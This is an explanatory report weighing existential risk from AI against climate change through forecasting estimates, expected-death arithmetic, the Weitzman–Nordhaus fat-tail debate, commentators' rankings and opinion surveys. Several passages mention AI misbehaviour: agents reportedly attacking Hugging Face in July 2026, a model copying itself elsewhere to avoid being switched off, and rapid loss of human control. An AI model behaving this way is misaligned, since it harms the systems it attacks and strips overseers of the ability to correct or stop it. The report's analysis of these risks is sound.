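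Events will do little to show which group was right. If someone trusts the AI experts and the superforecasters equally today, and humanity survives to 2100, their trust in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 50.7%, because the experts gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%. The groups' records on short-run questions don't help us choose between them either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

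The forecasts also depend on who agreed to take part. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat. This may have raised the experts' estimates. But Karger points out that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the danger to spend 50 hours forecasting it. Three superforecasters told him they were staying away because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did take part may have been more worried than the average superforecaster. He warns against assuming that the true probability lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or both too low.

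Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, so each person's answers partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is. Because that outlook affects every answer, a person's ranking of several threats is somewhat more informative than the absolute level of any one estimate. This makes the lack of a climate question a greater loss, since the same 169 people could have ranked climate change against AI.

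Karger suggests checking whether a decision would change if one group's figure replaced the other's. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 24 million lives on the experts' estimate of 3%, and about three million on the superforecasters' 0.38%. Most governments would consider saving either number of lives worth a great deal of money, so they wouldn't need to know which group was right. On the public's revised estimate of 1 in 30 million, the policy would save about 27 lives.

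## Can the two probabilities be compared?

The published probabilities for AI and climate change cover different outcomes by different dates, so they can't settle which is the greater threat. Ranking the two requires choosing what to measure, and several reasonable measures give different rankings.

### Counting expected deaths

Both threats can be put on one scale by multiplying the probability of an outcome by the number of people it would kill. With 8.2 billion people alive, the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 gives 246 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 31 million. Toby Ord's 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change gives about 8 million, if the catastrophe means extinction. By this measure, AI is the larger threat on either group's estimate.

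Climate change also kills people without threatening the species. Adding the 83 million temperature-related deaths that Bressler estimates brings its death total to about 91 million. Climate change then ranks below AI if we use the experts' figure and above it if we use the superforecasters'.

This calculation has several flaws. The tournament's forecasts run to 2100, while Ord's run to 2120. Ord was also estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Hadshar warns that these two differences prevent a direct comparison. Some of Ord's catastrophes could leave many people alive, so treating them all as extinction overstates the deaths. The figure of 83 million deaths is for 4.1°C of warming by 2100, well above the roughly 2.7°C that current policies imply. Bressler projects only 9 million deaths on a path to 2.4°C, which would put climate change below AI on both groups'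 figures.

The example is also unfair in the other direction, because it adds climate deaths short of extinction but leaves out the equivalent for AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing over a tenth of humanity within five years. Subtracting their 0.38% for extinction leaves about 1.75% for catastrophes that kill at least 820 million people but not nearly everyone, which adds at least 14 million expected deaths. The same step adds at least 74 million on the experts' figures. (Medians don't subtract exactly, so these are rough.)

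| Threat and what the total includes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| AI, experts: extinction only | 246 million |
| AI, experts: extinction and smaller catastrophes | at least 320 million |
| AI, superforecasters: extinction only | 31 million |
| AI, superforecasters: extinction and smaller catastrophes | at least 45 million |
| Climate: extinction only | 8 million |
| Climate: extinction, and temperature deaths at 2.4°C | 17 million |
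| Climate: extinction, and temperature deaths at 4.1°C | 91 million |

The comparison could also use years of life lost instead of deaths. Heat mostly kills elderly people, whereas extinction would kill children too. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a temperature death means 10 years of life lost and a death in an extinction means 40. The 91 million climate deaths would then amount to about 1.16 billion years lost and the superforecasters' 31 million AI deaths to about 1.25 billion, which would put AI narrowly ahead again.

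### What thresholds and deadlines do

Which of two risks ranks higher can depend on how many deaths count as a catastrophe, even when the same people forecast both risks for the same date. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

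The deadline can also change which risk ranks higher, so people planning for this decade and people planning for the century could draw opposite conclusions from the same forecasts. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.001% from nuclear weapons and 0.0001% from AI. For extinction by 2050, they put AI higher, at 0.03% against 0.01% for nuclear weapons.

The tournament had no question about a climate catastrophe, so no similar series exists for warming. Even if it had, a deadline of 2100 would leave out much of the harm, because ice sheets would keep melting and seas would keep rising for centuries afterwards.

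The five-year window excludes even more. If 820 million people died over fifty years instead of five, their deaths wouldn't count, even though they would add about 16 million deaths a year, roughly a quarter of the current annual number. The window excludes slow AI disasters as well as slow climate disasters, so a forecaster who was certain of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could still give AI a low probability of causing a "catastrophe".

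### Different evidence, and risks passed on

Climate estimates start from physics and observation. Ice cores, for example, give a direct record of carbon dioxide going back 800,000 years. Estimates of AI catastrophe rest mostly on argument and judgement. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that doubters of AI risk are making a grave mistake, but he concedes that the evidence is weaker for future superintelligent systems because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist.

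The contrast is weaker for the worst outcomes. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman describes a long chain of inferences from emissions to carbon dioxide in the air, then to global temperature, regional weather, adaptation and finally human welfare. Physics helps most with the early links. Ord's 1 in 1,000 also depends on the later links, so it too is largely a judgement.

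An expected-deaths calculation gives a guessed probability of 3% the same weight as a measured one. The quality of the evidence matters more for how much an estimate might change. A few more years of experience with highly capable AI could change a reasonable person's estimate by a large factor, while a few more years of temperature records probably won't do that for climate change.

Both threats can also kill indirectly, and a count of direct deaths leaves those deaths out. If drought and hunger led to a nuclear war, most people would attribute the deaths to the war. Suppose warming accounts for a tenth of the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe. That would add at least 3.3 million expected deaths (0.4% of 820 million) to the climate total, on top of the 8 million from extinction.

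Adding such deaths creates a new problem, because a war can have several necessary causes. If a war would not have happened without both a drought and an AI arms race, preventing either would have saved everyone who died in it. It makes sense to count all those deaths when judging the value of preventing the drought, and again when judging the value of preventing the arms race. But adding the two totals together would count the same people twice.

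### The weight of future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Some philosophers count each of those lives as a loss equal to a present death. Others think that never existing harms nobody, so extinction is terrible mainly for the people it kills.

Counting future lives can change the ranking, even without assuming that trillions of people will live among the stars. In the version of the example with 91 million expected deaths from climate change, climate change ranks above AI on the superforecasters' figure. If extinction would also prevent more than about 21 billion future lives, AI ranks higher. That is about 160 years of births at roughly 130 million a year.

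Economists often discount the future, giving less weight to benefits the later they arrive. If each year's births count 1% less than the previous year's, all future births together count as about 13 billion lives (130 million divided by 0.01), and climate change still ranks above AI. At 0.5%, they count as 26 billion, and AI ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on the discount rate, which no experiment can measure.

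This calculation also makes AI look worse by comparison, because it still counts temperature deaths only until 2100. Anyone who counts people born in 2300 should also count those whom the heat will harm. Extinction would probably still outweigh the harm from climate change, but by a smaller margin.

### Can the worst cases dominate the calculation?

So far this report has used a single probability for each catastrophe. Weitzman argued that for climate change, the answer may depend mostly on outcomes so extreme that nobody can estimate their probability well.

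Weitzman's argument concerns the tail of a probability distribution, which covers rare and extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, such as a bell curve's, the probability falls at least exponentially as outcomes get worse, while in a fat tail it falls much more slowly. He fitted a curve of each kind to the same assumptions about climate sensitivity, a 50% chance that it is above 3°C and a 15% chance that it is above 4.5°C. The thin-tailed curve gives less than a one-in-a-million chance of a sensitivity above 10°C, and the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4%, about 20,000 times as much. It is hard to tell from observations of ordinary climates which curve is right.

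Uncertainty about the distribution fattens the tail. If there is a 10% chance that the thin-tailed curve should be twice as wide, the chance of more than 10°C rises about a thousandfold, to nearly 0.1%, although the middle of the curve hardly changes.

The size of the loss matters as well as its probability. In the standard version of DICE, the economic model that Bressler adapted, 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19%. After two centuries of 2% annual growth, that loss would leave the economy about as large as if it had grown at 1.9% a year. Weitzman found this implausibly mild, though he noted that the model's designer had never meant its damage formula to be used for such temperatures.

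*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) combines the two problems in its "dismal theorem". As outcomes get worse, their probability falls, but the value of each remaining unit of consumption rises faster. The expected loss therefore has no finite limit, and by a cost-benefit calculation society should give up almost everything to avoid the risk.

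Weitzman didn't recommend that, and he later called infinity "a side show". An economist can remove it by assuming a maximum temperature or a maximum loss, but the result then depends heavily on the limit chosen, and nobody has a good reason for choosing one over another. He thought emission cuts should be treated partly as insurance. On his fat-tailed curve, raising greenhouse gases from the equivalent of 500 ppm of carbon dioxide to 800 ppm increases median warming from 2.5 to 4.5°C, but it makes 10°C almost six times as likely.

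### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who designed DICE, objected in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. But real societies accept some tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

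Nordhaus also thought that scientists could put a ceiling on climate sensitivity. In the past, carbon dioxide caused warming, but warming also released carbon dioxide, so a simple comparison of the two in ice cores should overstate how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet. He used such a comparison to suggest a ceiling of about 12°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which is uncomfortably high but low enough to avoid an infinite loss.

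His other test used economic history. In his simplified version of the theorem, consumption c has a probability proportional to c^k when it is close to zero, and the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to c^(−α). The number α measures aversion to risk. If α is 2, halving people's consumption makes each remaining dollar worth four times as much, and if α is 4, sixteen times. The expected value of an extra unit stays finite only if:

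α < 1 + k

Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and his estimates of k ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. If k is 3, the theorem applies only if α is at least 4, which he considered higher than people's choices normally imply. But output in those countries fell while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid. A worldwide disaster would leave no one outside to help, so its tail could be fatter.

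Nordhaus also criticised how Weitzman had reached his most alarming figures, a 5% chance of eventually passing 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of passing 20°C. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits from 22 studies, which gives small, uncertain studies too much influence, and then raised the result to allow for carbon that warming might release. Weitzman himself called the figures "unbelievably crude". They now look too high, and so do the probabilities from the fat-tailed curve he used in 2011. That curve gives about an 11% chance of a climate sensitivity above 5°C, whereas the IPCC's 2021 range implies roughly 5%.

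The published version of the reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), again says that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus is persuasive about the infinite loss, but Weitzman's narrower point still holds, because assumptions about the tail can change the answer substantially even with a ceiling of 12°C. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks the two economists disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities should count when economists give political advice.

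### Does AI have a fat tail too?

Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" among other possible tail events, and Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen scenarios that might be as bad as the worst warming. Weitzman thought climate change was more critical, but said this judgment might be "little more than raw intuition".

By his own test, people have even less reason to trust a thin tail for AI than for the climate. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions, and less about modified crops because natural selection has already tried countless genetic changes. Superintelligence has no record of past cases and no comparable history of natural experiments.

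A simple formula reproduces one of Weitzman's examples and makes it possible to apply the same reasoning to both threats:

w = pλ / (1 + pλ)

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe that ends humanity, λ is the value of survival as a multiple of consumption, and w is the share of consumption that society would give up to eliminate the risk. The formula assumes an α of 2 and no discounting. Weitzman's example used a p of 0.5% and a λ of 1,000, which gives a w of 83%.

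| Probability used | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, experts (3%) | 75% | 97% |
| AI, superforecasters (0.38%) | 28% | 79% |
| Climate change, Ord (0.1%) | 9% | 50% |

These percentages aren't suitable as budgets, since no policy on offer would remove either risk completely. λ is a value judgement about the worth of humanity's survival, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 increases the climate figure more than fivefold. With any single λ, the more probable threat still ranks first. Weitzman's argument is therefore a reason to take both threats seriously, but ranking them still requires the probabilities that people already dispute.

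Nordhaus also points out that a decision depends on how much a policy changes the risk, and the theorem includes no policies. If nothing could prevent the worst outcome, that outcome would give no reason to choose one policy over another, however terrible it was. This difficulty applies equally to AI.

### Would there be time to react?

Yampolskiy compares climate change to a soft takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence over years. In a hard takeoff, the change could take days, which he likens to the planet warming by 100 degrees in a week. He concludes that AI may be "less forgiving" than climate change. He admits nobody knows how fast a takeoff would be, but thinks it is prudent to prepare for the worst case.

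The comparison is fair about speed, and Weitzman agrees that a slow disaster gives people more chance to learn and change course. But this helps only if people can still undo the damage once they see it. Waiting to see how bad things get can work for sulphur dioxide, because the air clears soon after the pollution stops, but carbon dioxide lasts much longer. By a rule of thumb that Weitzman takes from a 2009 study, about 70% of the excess over the pre-industrial level remains after a century of zero emissions, and about 40% after a thousand years. A peak of 800 ppm would fall only to about 650 ppm in the first hundred years.

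Ending emissions would roughly stop the warming, but most of the earlier warming would remain. The main emergency option would be to put reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. In 2009 Weitzman wanted much more research on this because it looked cheap and fast, but he warned that the side effects were largely unknown and could be nasty.

AI is far easier to reverse at first. A company can switch off a faulty model within minutes and retrain it, unless the model has copied itself elsewhere or the company has let the public download it. Each tonne of carbon dioxide makes climate change slightly harder to undo, whereas nearly all the loss of control over AI could come at once, possibly before anyone noticed. OpenAI took about a week to find that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That delay did limited harm, but an entire hard takeoff could take less than a week.

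The risk from AI could also resemble climate change more closely than Yampolskiy's comparison suggests. With gradual disempowerment, people would have decades of warning, but the process would get harder to reverse every year.

A forecaster who gives AI a 3% chance of causing extinction has presumably already considered whether people would react in time, so warning time shouldn't lower that estimate again. It matters more for deciding when to act. The harm from waiting is fairly predictable for climate change, since each year of emissions at the current rate adds about 0.02°C of warming that will last for centuries. For AI, waiting might do almost no harm for years and then be catastrophic. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0001%.

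## Who ranks which threat first, and on what grounds?

In September 2026 the argument over which threat matters more moved from forecasters to newspapers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit over fears that people would be unable to control the AI his industry was building. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon hadn't said what anyone should do about it. Later that month, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations, Harlan asked in *The New York Times* whether AI had overtaken climate change as a threat to humanity. He expected Presidents Trump and Xi to discuss AI safety, but probably not the climate, when they met that week.

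People who rank AI first usually do so because it could end humanity, perhaps soon, while those who rank climate change first usually argue that it already kills people and that the remedies are known. Both claims can be true, so much of the disagreement is about which of these considerations should count most.

### The case for putting AI first

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. In an interview on 5 May, reported in Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he called climate change "a huge risk too" but said AI "might end up being more urgent". He said people can deal with warming if they stop burning carbon, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

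The remedy for climate change is known, but global emissions haven't clearly started to fall. Even if they ended, most of the existing warming would last for centuries, so Hinton's assurance that things would eventually be okay is too cheerful. The lack of a remedy for AI is a good reason to pay for research, but it doesn't make the danger larger or bring it closer. Hinton separately believed that the danger was close, but he still dismissed a proposed six-month pause in development as "utterly unrealistic". According to *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023), he wanted companies to keep developing AI while spending comparable resources on making it safe.

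Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, thinks people waste their time comparing how bad the two threats are, because the important difference is how soon they arrive. In his view, AI is developing faster than laws and institutions can adapt, and decisions over the next few years could affect how people handle every other problem, including warming. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* raises a similar possibility for climate researchers, whose plans often assume that the world of 2050 will work much like today's.

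This is probably the best reason to put AI first, because it holds even if the two threats are equally bad. But it depends heavily on when general AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, there is little time to prepare, whereas the surveyed experts' median of 2050 would leave time to work on both problems. Acting on AI first also doesn't require anyone to stop building wind farms, since the two kinds of work need different people.

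Toby Ord told Harlan that he considers AI the greater risk among the things that could end humanity, which fits the odds he published in 2020. His claim covers only the end of humanity, so he could consistently believe that warming will kill more people this century. Bill Gates has moved in a similar direction without giving a ranking. In 2025 he published an essay arguing that warming would not wipe out humanity and that people could go on living well in most of the world, a view many climate scientists dispute. In August 2026 he published another on the dangers of AI.

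*AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (The Spectator, 2026) ranks AI first based on the odds that AI's own developers give. Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go really badly at 25%, Hinton has mentioned 10% and 20%, and AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%. The columnist concludes that even a 1 in 20 chance of losing everyone "very soon" is a worse bet than losing many people over decades. But the 14.4% is for the next hundred years rather than "very soon", and Amodei's 25% includes outcomes short of extinction. There is also no comparable survey of climate scientists for the columnist to set these figures against.

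The columnist adds that people selling AI have every commercial reason to be reassuring, so their alarm must be sincere. Others think the companies' commercial interests make the alarm less credible. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry has imposed. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) says the warnings are so full of marketing language that it is hard to tell how threatening the technology is, and suggests that some of the talk serves to keep share prices up. A powerful product can attract investors because it sounds dangerous, and strict regulation can burden small rivals more than large firms. Neither motive explains why so many academics, who sell nothing, have given the same warning. The companies' motives are a reason to discount their executives' warnings, but they don't settle whether the warnings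 are true.

### What the 2023 statement left out

On 30 May 2023, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. They agreed that preventing human extinction by AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and ...".

The absence of climate change doesn't imply a ranking, because "such as" introduces examples and "alongside" puts AI level with the other dangers. The signatories also include Bill McKibben, one of America's best-known climate campaigners, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, who are unlikely to think warming unimportant. Later that year another signatory, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked only for equal treatment of the two risks. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, citing *The Guardian*,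 reports that he proposed starting oversight of AI with a body like the IPCC.

Readers of the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* guessed at tactical reasons for the omission of climate change, though none claimed to speak for the Center. One was surprised by the omission because climate change is the major risk the world is handling comparatively well. Another thought many people would refuse to sign anything that put AI on a par with warming. A third worried that in American politics, the left might take the comparison as a sign of not caring about the climate, and the right might conclude that AI risk was equally fake.

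The Center avoided the comparison, but the part of that prediction about the right still came true. According to Harlan, Trump wrote in September 2026 that the warnings about AI came from the same people who had recently said climate change would end the world. He has called climate change a hoax and, according to Salon, has called an AI apocalypse a hoax too.

### The case for putting climate first

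Leah Stokes, who studies environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, complained in September 2026 that AI was taking up everyone's attention. She wrote that warming is already killing people, while the existential threat from AI is hypothetical. Harlan reports that she pointed to that summer's deadly heatwaves in Europe and a catastrophic ice collapse in Nepal in August. Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, describes friends discussing a meme about a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity while others in the same room tried to reach people they knew in Nepal.

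Present deaths prove that a threat is real, but not that it is the largest. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year and road crashes about 1.2 million, both well above the WHO's projection of 250,000 a year from climate change in the 2030s and 2040s. Few people would conclude that road safety should come before the climate, because the damage from warming will grow and last for centuries. That reasoning is good, but it relies on a forecast of future harm, as does the concern about AI. The difference is one of degree, since the forecast for warming is much better founded.

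AI has also played a part in real deaths, though not through misalignment. The columnist in The Spectator describes a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026 and killed three civilians. People had sent the drone there, but an onboard chip chose the final target. Critics of military AI would call that a present harm, but it is not evidence that a superintelligence will take over.

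Stokes has a stronger case if certainty about remedies counts as well as certainty about harm. Solar panels and electric cars already work, and each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided lowers peak warming by a roughly predictable amount. Nobody knows how much a million dollars of alignment research lowers the risk from AI. Hinton started from the same contrast and reached the opposite ranking, but the two conclusions are compatible. It makes sense to spend heavily on using known remedies while also funding the search for missing ones, which usually costs far less.

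Other scientists would put less weight on certainty. Katherine Richardson, of the University of Copenhagen, told Harlan that nearly all human progress since the Stone Age has happened within a narrow range of temperatures, so nobody knows whether people could thrive in a world two or three degrees hotter. She also warned that people could lose control of the warming, and many researchers describe the danger from AI in the same way. Her argument makes climate change more frightening but also more like AI, because the worst outcomes of both are uncertain.

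People can rank climate change first without dismissing AI. Bhattacharya and Bera, who write a climate newsletter for the Indian newspaper *Mint*, call the widely repeated 10 to 25% odds of an AI catastrophe unscientific, but think people should take odds that high seriously.

### Which threat gets the attention?

Each side believes the other gets all the attention. In June, Chatonsky (2026) wrote in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* that the world was taking climate change seriously but barely taking AI seriously at all. On 4 September, the columnist in The Spectator counted 156 articles about hosepipe bans in a single weekend and only a few paragraphs about the drone, by an admittedly unscientific method. Within a fortnight, Stokes complained that AI had pushed out everything else.

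Coxon's resignation came between the two complaints, so headlines may have shifted in those two weeks. But the writers are also measuring different things. Chatonsky looks at institutions and money. Climate change has the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, and rules that make listed Australian companies disclose their exposure to it, while AI has nothing on that scale. Stokes looks at news coverage and public attention, so both complaints could be right.

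In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Bregman accuses liberals, academics and journalists, his own side, of responding to AI as climate deniers responded to warming. He remembers people who denied that the planet was warming, then denied that humans were responsible, then said it wouldn't be so bad. The comparison is fair to anyone who dismissed each new AI ability as impossible until it appeared. It is less fair to people who accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that it will seize power, because climate deniers were rejecting measurements and there are no measurements of an AI takeover to reject.

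### Do people just fear what is new?

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, doubts that fear is a good guide to either danger. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity*. People drive more often than they fly, so they worry less about driving, even though it is more dangerous. Hammitt expects AI to cause much concern, whether or not the concern is warranted, because AI is poorly understood and outside most people's control.

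His example works because airlines have decades of crash statistics showing that the fear is exaggerated. Nobody has such statistics for superintelligence, so people's fear of it may be justified even if its novelty explains why they are afraid. Familiarity can also make people underestimate a threat. Seth Baum, who heads the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Harlan that people get used to gradual changes and come to see them as normal. On that view, people fear climate change too little, and they might also overlook an AI disaster that arrives through slow automation, which Baum considers possible.

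Hammitt's theory predicts too much fear of AI. The columnist in The Spectator offers the reverse theory, that people are "calibrated for the slow, certain threat" and look away from one that is fast and strange, and so fear AI too little. Either theory can explain a given level of worry after the fact, so neither helps much in deciding which threat is worse.

Other people think neither threat should rank first. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping a laboratory and killing millions, he would choose the virus without hesitation.

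In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Schliesser (2026) finds it odd that people worried about AI and people worried about the climate hardly interact, and he thinks their rivalry keeps people from learning something useful. In many societies the public associates fear about the climate with the centre-left and fear about AI with the libertarian right, although he doesn't think this association is fully fixed. Yet both problems, in his view, need a political solution. To align an AI with "our" aspirations, people would first have to agree on what those are. The climate movement has struggled for decades with similar disagreements over who should pay, how much risk to accept and what sort of society to build. He sees little curiosity about this failure among people who fear AI, which makes him doubt that they will do any better.

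His argument fits some parts of the AI problem better than others. Nearly everyone can agree that a model shouldn't break into other companies' computers, so stopping that is mostly a technical job. The argument fits slowing development well, because companies and countries have to share the losses and each gains if the others slow down first.

### Is AI doom a kind of prophecy?

Some critics think predictions of an AI apocalypse deserve less trust than climate science because they more closely resemble religious prophecy. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has described the resemblance in detail. Early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers expected God to end history and resurrect people in perfect new bodies. Some twentieth-century writers on robotics expected evolution to bring about a similar change, with people uploading their minds into machines and living on in a virtual paradise.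 Climate scientists, by contrast, project a physical process they can already measure, and they expect no sudden break with it. The critics add that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction. Likeness to religion is also a poor test of truth. The columnist in The Spectator applies the comparison to the climate movement, describing it in terms of sin, penance and redemption, with recycling as a ritual and shame about flying. If that description is fair, it captures something about how people talk about warming, but it doesn't change the temperature measurements.

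Schliesser sees plenty of Christian ideas in both movements, but he denies that scientific fear of the end has to come from Christianity. The Stoics of ancient Rome thought that worlds ended again and again, and Seneca wrote about this in his work on comets. After Newton published his laws of motion, one of the first great open questions was whether the solar system was stable or whether planets might collide. Eighteenth-century scientists worked on it for decades, developed new mathematics, and found that the system was more stable than people had feared. Fear of the end of the world had led to good science, which then calmed the fear. Schliesser is not hopeful that this will happen again, since he can't think of any likely discovery that would end the dread about either AI or the climate.

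Two of the people Broad and Metz interviewed make a better version of the criticism, which is that people were convinced before they had the evidence. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and was at Oxford when these ideas took shape there, says too many thinkers interpret every event in light of a story they have been telling for more than a decade. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, says the frame was in place before modern neural networks took off and hasn't changed since.

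A prediction can come before its evidence and still be right. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, decades before anyone could detect the warming. The test is whether new evidence could change the believers' minds. The concerned forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did name events that would lower their estimates, which prophets rarely do. But neither they nor the sceptics expected to change their estimates much, so Korman has a point, and it applies to both sides.

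### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Another complaint is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and false information. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt says that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk because they think it comes at the expense of other issues. The Center for AI Safety has always said that both need attention. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks that people should deal with while preparing for worse.

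Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested the complaint in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, others saw headlines about its immediate harms, and others saw headlines about its benefits. All then rated how much various risks worried them.

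Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, which is that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so worrying about catastrophe makes them worry less about immediate harms.

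However, survey participants can rate every risk as serious, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Distraction could therefore still happen among editors, legislators and funders, whom Hoes and Gilardi didn't study. The study also can't show what months of coverage would do, because participants saw the headlines only briefly.

The experiments also can't show whether fear of AI crowds out concern about the climate, because the researchers asked about different risks from AI, not about warming. The closest evidence is from the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same group of people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that COVID-19 had reduced their concern about climate change. AI might be different, but testing that would take an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's with climate questions added. Stokes mostly fears a loss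 of political attention, and the agenda of the Trump–Xi meeting is more relevant to that than any survey of the public.

### How larger groups rank the two

Surveys seldom use the same wording for AI and climate change. For example, the World Economic Forum's entries in the table are "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" and "extreme weather events".

| Who answered, and when | Question | AI | Climate |
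|---|---|---|---|
| 105 thinkers, about 2018 (Vice) | What worries you most about the future? | 19 answers | 17 answers |
| US adults, April 2023 (YouGov) | How concerned are you that this will cause the end of the human race? | 46% concerned | about half concerned |
| Adults in 25 countries, spring 2025 (Pew) | AI: are you more concerned or more excited about its growing use in daily life? Climate: is it a major threat to your country? | 34% more concerned | 67% a major threat |
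| Over 1,300 experts, August–September 2025 (World Economic Forum) | How severe is each risk's likely impact over two years? | 30th | 4th |
| The same experts | How severe is it over ten years? | 5th | 1st |

The first row comes from *We Asked 105 Experts What Worries Them Most About the Future*, a project by Vice's technology site, Motherboard. The page is undated, but one respondent says the last Moon landing was 46 years ago, which suggests 2018. The editors sorted the answers into themes. "Digital technologies, automation, and artificial intelligence" had the most answers, with 19, while climate and the environment had 17.

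A lead of two answers means little, especially since the editors warn that many answers fit several themes. The oceanographer Jules Jaffe named both AI and climate change, and they filed his answer under technology. At least four of the 19 answers in that group don't concern AI (one is about the future of journalism). Those that do are about bias, lost jobs, manipulation, and software that makes life-or-death decisions without enough supervision. None describes a machine escaping human control, while two of the climate answers raise the possibility that people will make the planet unliveable or themselves extinct. So although AI narrowly came first, the survey contains more fear of extinction from environmental damage than from AI.

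YouGov comes closest to a direct comparison, because it asked about each possible cause of human extinction in the same way. Slightly more respondents were concerned about climate change than about AI, and about two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons. Pew's two figures are further apart, but they aren't directly comparable, because a person can be excited about using AI at work and still consider it a major threat.

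Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, another American survey from 2023, reports that 59% of the population agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% mentioned that other priorities were more important, and climate change came up particularly often. So about 9% of the population (36% of 26%) objected on the grounds of other priorities of any kind. Most Americans apparently saw no conflict between worrying about AI and about something else, though agreeing with the statement didn't require them to choose.

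The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* has the most useful ranking because the same experts assessed both threats over two years and over ten. AI rose further than any other risk between the two-year and ten-year rankings, reaching fifth place, but environmental risks still took the top three places. These ranks depend on how the Forum divides the two subjects. It lists biodiversity loss separately from critical change to Earth systems, and it lists misinformation and cyber insecurity, which AI can worsen, separately from AI. The experts were also judging harm to economies and societies in general, and the AI entry covers everything from job losses upwards, so its rank is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

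The answers from the experts the Forum surveyed still conflict with the argument that AI should come first because it will arrive sooner. They expected extreme weather to be among the worst problems within two years and put AI near the bottom of the list of 33, whereas Hinton and Hopkins consider AI more pressing than climate change. The experts answered almost a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the Forum's next survey should show whether the attack changed their minds.

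## Could each threat make the other worse, or better?

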